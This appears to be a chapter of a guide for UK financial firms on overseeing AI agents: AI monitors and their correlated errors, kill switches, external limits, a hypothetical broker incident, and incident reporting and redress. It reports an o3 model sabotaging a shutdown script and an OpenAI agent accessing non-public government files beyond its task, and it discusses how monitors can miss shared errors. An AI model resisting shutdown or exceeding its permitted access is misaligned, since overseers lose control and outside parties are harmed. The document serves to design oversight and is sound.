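A second AI system can check all 2,000 actions, including the intermediate steps that no reviewer has time to read. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of the wrong actions and 1% of the sound ones. It would send staff 48 cases a day, 28 of them errors and about 20 false alarms. Reviewing these for six minutes each would take about five hours, and if staff caught 80% of the errors sent to them, they would again find about 22. This is the main case for AI monitors, which the FSB included among its forms of oversight. The Asian Banker reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

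Anthropic's auto mode uses such a monitor, a separate model that checks a coding agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In the company's own tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic shows the monitor the user's requests and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. A bank's monitor could likewise work from the documents and tool calls instead of the agent's summary.

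The main objection is that both systems may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. Both studies used benchmark questions or similar tasks, so the overlap in sanctions screening could be larger or smaller.

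In the example, shared blind spots might halve the monitor's catch rate to 35%. It would then flag 14 of the 40 errors, and staff would find about 11. The monitor would still produce its usual 20 false alarms, so it would appear to be working. As with a risk ranking, people review only the cases it selects, so they don't see the errors it misses.

A monitor that uses a different vendor's model should share fewer of the agent's errors, but two products with different names may use the same underlying model, so the firm has to ask which model each one uses. Conventional software is a better monitor for checks as simple as comparing two birth dates, because it does not make a language model's mistakes. For all other checks, the firm should test the monitor on the agent's real errors, including those that customers reported and those that staff found in random samples. Errors that staff invent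 may be easier for the monitor to recognise than errors that a similar model made.

An AI monitor cannot provide the human involvement the law requires. If one AI refuses an applicant and another approves the refusal, the decision is still solely automated. A UK firm may choose this arrangement, but it must then tell the applicant about the decision and let her contest it with a person.

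## Stopping an agent and repairing the harm

Reviewers and monitors miss some errors, so a firm also needs a way to stop its agent and correct what the agent has already done. Switching off the model is quick, but stopping the effects of its actions is harder because the agent may already have emails waiting in a queue, orders at a broker and hundreds of half-finished cases.

### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

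The software that executes the tool calls can halt the agent between any two of them, but some stopping points are safer than others. If the agent opens an account with one call and blocks payments on it with the next, a stop between the two leaves the account open with no block. The firm can avoid this by building a single call that opens the account with payments already blocked. It should also give every action its own reference number, so that the ledger can detect a call repeated after a restart and not open a second account.

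| Means of interruption | What it does | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing new tasks | The agent finishes its current cases but receives no more | Errors in the cases it is already working on |
| Withdrawing credentials | Other systems reject the agent's calls because its access keys no longer work | Actions those systems have already accepted |
| Holding outputs | Messages, payments or new accounts take effect only after a set delay | Errors that nobody notices before the delay ends |
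| Blocking in the receiving system | The ledger or email server refuses a type of action | Harm done through any other system |

Pausing new tasks is the least disruptive option, because the agent finishes its current cases and leaves nothing half done. It suits a minor fault, such as clumsy wording in reminders. If the agent is skipping sanctions checks, letting it finish those cases would add to the damage.

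Withdrawing an agent's credentials cuts it off mid-task, but some systems issue access passes that stay valid for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and never check whether the firm has cancelled them. Each agent also needs credentials that no other software shares, because a bank will hesitate to stop its onboarding agent if doing so would also shut down card payments. An agent without credentials cannot undo its own work, so staff need separate access to do that.

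A hold on outgoing messages protects customers before anyone knows that something is wrong. If every email waits 15 minutes, staff who discover a fault can delete the emails still waiting. The hold also delays correct messages, and it is of little use in a live chat.

Blocking the agent in the receiving system is the most selective option. The ledger can reject the agent's requests to open accounts while still letting it look up balances, and the block works even if the agent's own software is faulty. But a firm can do this only in systems it controls, and the ledger cannot distinguish justified account openings from unjustified ones.

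According to Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has raised the need for "kill switches" to protect markets from system-wide harm by autonomous agents. In practice, a bank would need several of these controls, and someone on duty at all hours with the authority to use them.

### Limits outside the model

A firm can write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions, but that doesn't guarantee the model will comply. If the agent complied 99.9% of the time and received 50,000 requests a month for refunds above £50, it would still break the limit about 50 times a month. Payment software can enforce the limit regardless of what the model generates, by rejecting every refund call above £50.

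An agent may also disobey an instruction to stop. In tests that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests used artificial tasks and a model that is now old, so the figure doesn't predict how a bank's agent would behave. The result is still a good reason to put the stop control in software that the agent cannot change.

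Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that the FCA uses the term "harness engineering" for the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its outputs useful, safe and reliable. The FCA was summarising what firms had told it, and the summary creates no new expectations.

The best-known failure of this kind in finance involved conventional software at the US broker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty code sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. The SEC found that Knight lacked an adequate control at the point just before orders left for the market. A limit on the total value of orders at that point would have capped the loss, even before anyone understood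 the fault.

A limit enforced outside the agent can cover only what the firm can state as a rule. Software can cap a refund or require a sanctions screening result, but it cannot reliably detect a misleading sentence.

### A stop on an invented day

A hypothetical UK broker has an agent that opens accounts and answers customers day and night. At 09:00 an employee loads a new policy file with a page missing. As a result, the agent stops waiting for the sanctions database to reply before it opens an account, and it quotes last year's transfer fee of £25 instead of the current £40. Staff stop the agent at 15:00. By then it has opened 30 accounts without waiting for the sanctions database, sent 1,200 messages and left another 400 applications half complete.

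Staff address the most serious harm first by blocking new accounts in the ledger. They then hold all outgoing email, pause new tasks and withdraw the agent's credentials. If they had only paused new tasks, the agent would have kept processing the 400 applications and opened more accounts without a sanctions result.

The broker already blocks outgoing payments for the first four hours of every new account, which limits the damage.

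| What staff find | Number | What the broker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applications half complete | 400 | Reverse: repeat any faulty step and continue |
| New accounts from which no money has left | 27 | Reverse: run the missing check, then keep or close the account |
| New accounts from which money has left | 3 | Run the check, but the payments are final |
| Correct messages | 950 | Nothing |
| Messages with the wrong fee, customer has not acted | 238 | Correct |
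| Messages with the wrong fee, customer has acted | 12 | Compensate |

According to the event log, 150 of the 400 applications passed the sanctions step after 09:00. Those 150 must repeat the step, and the other 250 can continue from where they stopped. Most holders of the 27 accounts will never notice that anything happened.

A correction is enough for the 238 customers who have read the wrong fee and done nothing. Of the 12 who acted, 11 paid £40 for a transfer after the agent had quoted £25, so the broker refunds £15 to each, or £165 in all. The twelfth sold a £10,000 fund holding to move the money, and the fund's price has since risen by 4%. The broker can buy the holding back for her if it pays the extra £400 itself.

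If the holders of the three remaining accounts pass the sanctions check, there is nothing to repair. If one of them is on a sanctions list, no payment to a customer can put that right, and the broker has to freeze whatever is left in the account and report the breach.

### How detection time multiplies the harm

The fault produced five accounts and about 42 wrong fee quotes an hour. If those rates hold, the totals depend on how long the agent runs before someone stops it.

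| Time until the stop | Accounts opened without the check | Of these, past the four-hour block | Messages with the wrong fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 0 | 42 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 0 | 167 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 10 | 250 |
| 24 hours | 120 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 840 | 820 | 7,000 |

If the agent makes *r* errors an hour, the hold lasts *h* hours and the agent is stopped after *T* hours, then *r* × (*T* − *h*) errors have passed the hold, or zero if *T* is shorter than *h*. With a four-hour hold, stopping after 24 hours instead of six produces four times as many faulty accounts but ten times as many past the hold. The harm that a firm cannot easily reverse therefore grows proportionally faster than the time taken to stop the agent. The number of half-complete applications doesn't grow in this way, because 400 are in progress at any moment.

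The time taken to stop an agent includes any delay after someone notices the problem. If an employee spots the wrong fee at 14:20 and takes 40 minutes to find a manager who may stop the agent, the delay adds about three accounts and 28 wrong quotes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that, in the FCA's view, firms using AI safely monitor live outcomes and clearly define what triggers escalation. In this case, software that compared the number of new accounts with the number of sanctions results would have found a mismatch at the first account and could have stopped the agent within minutes. Automatic stops will sometimes be false alarms, but an hour's unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a day of faulty accounts.

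An agent that produced ten unsuitable plans a week for two years before anyone noticed would affect 1,040 clients, and stopping it would not change the investments those clients already hold.

### Manual fallback and the customers left waiting

Once the agent stops, someone else has to do its work. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options, stress-test their AI systems and understand how much they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers (2026).

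The broker's quickest fallback is to restore the previous policy file and retest the agent. This works only because the fault lies in the file. If a change to the vendor's model had caused the fault, the broker might have to test and switch to another model, or return the work to staff.

Suppose the repair takes three days. The broker receives 130 applications a day, and six trained employees can complete ten each, so the queue grows by 70 a day, from 400 to 610. If the repaired agent can handle 200 applications a day, it needs another three days to bring the queue back to 400. The six employees also have to remember how to do the work. If a firm has not opened an account by hand for a year, the people who knew how may have left, so it makes sense to run the process manually for half a day every few months.

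The broker's staff should look for applications with deadlines or signs of hardship and handle those first, rather than working through the queue strictly by date. For example, an applicant who wants to use this year's ISA allowance must do so by 5 April. Her application starts in the reversible group, but once that deadline passes, the broker can only compensate her. Staff should give everyone else a realistic date and a way to reach a person.

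Restarting the agent needs as much care as stopping it. The broker could let it handle 20 applications with a person approving each one, compare its results with those of the staff, and raise the volume only if the results match.

### Late detection in the Medicare incident

One well-documented incident happened outside finance. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

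OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access, following a review of its agents' past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, 29 days later, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, 88 days after the access.

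Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

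Most of the 83 days until the email passed before OpenAI knew, so faster disclosure would have saved at most 29 of them. A bank could detect such incidents sooner by checking each agent's tool calls against its permitted list every day instead of reviewing months of runs afterwards. Later reviews can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

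A bank could also have an outsider's agent in its systems, as Services Australia did. It would then depend on its staff reading a warning from outside, so it should give vendors and other firms a contact that staff check even at weekends.

Firms usually report incidents to financial regulators in confidence, so the number of public cases is a poor guide to how often agents at banks, brokers and insurers exceed their limits.

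### Incident reporting

New UK rules on operational incidents start on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) defines an incident as an event or series of linked events that disrupts a firm's operations and either disrupts a service to an outside user or affects that user's data. The FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* explains that, until then, firms subject to its Principle 11 must tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told.

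The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's information systems and harm its data or services.

| | UK rules from March 2027 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| When a firm must report | It reasonably believes the incident risks intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of firms, or market stability or confidence | The incident is "major" under set criteria |
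| First report | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets a threshold; payment firms within 4 hours of detection | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Later reports | None for most firms; banks and some others update the report and finish it within 30 working days of resolution | A second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month after that |

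Morgan Lewis' *Looking ahead UK FCA new operational incident and third party reporting rules* (2026) describes the UK trigger as less prescriptive than DORA's. Under DORA, an incident is major only if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or crosses at least two other thresholds. These include more than 10% of the service's clients affected, costs over €100,000 and more than two hours of downtime for a critical service.

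Neither regime fits an agent's mistakes very well. An agent that quotes the wrong fee to 7,000 people has disrupted nothing in the ordinary sense, because the broker's systems are all running normally. The UK definition probably covers some of these cases, though. In one of the FCA's examples, an employee uploads an incorrect configuration file, which leads the firm to misallocate customers' money. A faulty policy file for an agent could cause a similar error.

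Stopping the agent may also count towards DORA's reporting thresholds. If onboarding is a critical service, shutting it down for more than two hours meets one of the criteria, even though the wrong decisions before the shutdown might not have met any. A manager might therefore delay stopping the agent to avoid having to report. The firm can reduce this temptation by letting staff stop the agent on suspicion and guaranteeing not to penalise them for false alarms.

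The reporting deadlines would not have shortened most of the delay in the Medicare case even if they had applied to OpenAI. In the UK, except for payment firms, the deadline runs from when the firm decides that an incident meets a threshold. Under DORA, the firm must first be aware of the incident. A firm that fails to notice a faulty agent for 54 days can therefore still report on time. Only its duty to have adequate systems and controls covers those 54 days.

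Firms can report an incident before they know everything about it. Most UK firms will complete a single form with ten mandatory fields, according to *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting* (2026). Banks will file in stages, and the FCA has cut the information it requests at the start so that they can focus on containing the incident. In the invented case, the broker could first report the time of detection and the 30 accounts, then add the cause later.

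### Near-misses

On 19 October 2026, Rusu confirmed that the FCA would extend major incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, and she called near-miss reporting for agents "a regulatory priority", as Legal 500 reports.

This is hard to reconcile with the guidance the FCA published in March, which excludes near-misses from the new incident form, including incidents that a firm contains before they meet a threshold. But the guidance also reminds firms that Principle 11 and another general rule may require them to notify the FCA of such events through their usual supervisory contact. The easiest way to reconcile the two is for firms to report significant AI near-misses through that contact. A speech cannot amend the FCA's rules, so a firm that wants certainty will have to ask the FCA or wait for further guidance.

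Firms also need to decide what counts as a near-miss. If the ledger rejects 100 unauthorised calls a day, the control is working, and the regulator would learn very little from 100 reports. An event deserves a report if the last remaining control stopped it, or if only luck prevented harm. Suppose the broker had blocked payments on new accounts for two days instead of four hours. Nobody on a sanctions list could have moved money before the 15:00 stop, but the agent would still have opened 30 accounts without a check. The FCA would have good reason to want a report, because another firm with the same software might have a shorter block.

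### Telling clients and paying them back

Under DORA, a firm must tell clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests, and what it has done to limit the damage. UK payment firms have a similar duty. If an agent sends one customer's details to another, the firm must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours under EU and UK data protection law, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

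The 250 customers in the invented case may not fall under any of these rules, but the UK's Consumer Duty still covers them. It requires firms to act in good faith, which Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* describes as honest, fair and open dealing. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm to retail customers must take appropriate action, including redress where due, even if nobody has complained.

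The broker therefore has to use its log to find the 12 customers who acted on the wrong fee. Some of them will never discover the mistake, because a person who paid £40 may not remember being quoted £25. The FCA has been paying more attention to how firms look for such harm. In March 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in identifying harm, according to Lexis+'s *FCA Consumer Duty*. A consultation by the FCA and Financial Ombudsman also has a chapter on how firms identify, report and rectify harm.

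A person should approve the correction before the broker sends it, because the agent's wording caused the problem. The message should include the wrong fee, the right fee, what the customer can do if she relied on the wrong one, and a way to reach someone. She couldn't tell from an apology that mentions only "a technical issue" whether she has lost anything.

UK complaints rules generally give a firm eight weeks to send its final response. The customer can then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, normally within six months. In the United States, a broker's customer more often goes to FINRA arbitration.

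Redress normally aims to put the customer where she would have been without the mistake. This is simple for a £15 fee but difficult for advice, because the firm has to work out what it should have recommended. For the woman saving for a flat, a suitable plan would have kept most of her £60,000 in cash, so her compensation would be close to the £15,300 she lost, plus interest. If the agent had instead put too little of a pension into shares, the firm would have to estimate years of returns the client never received.
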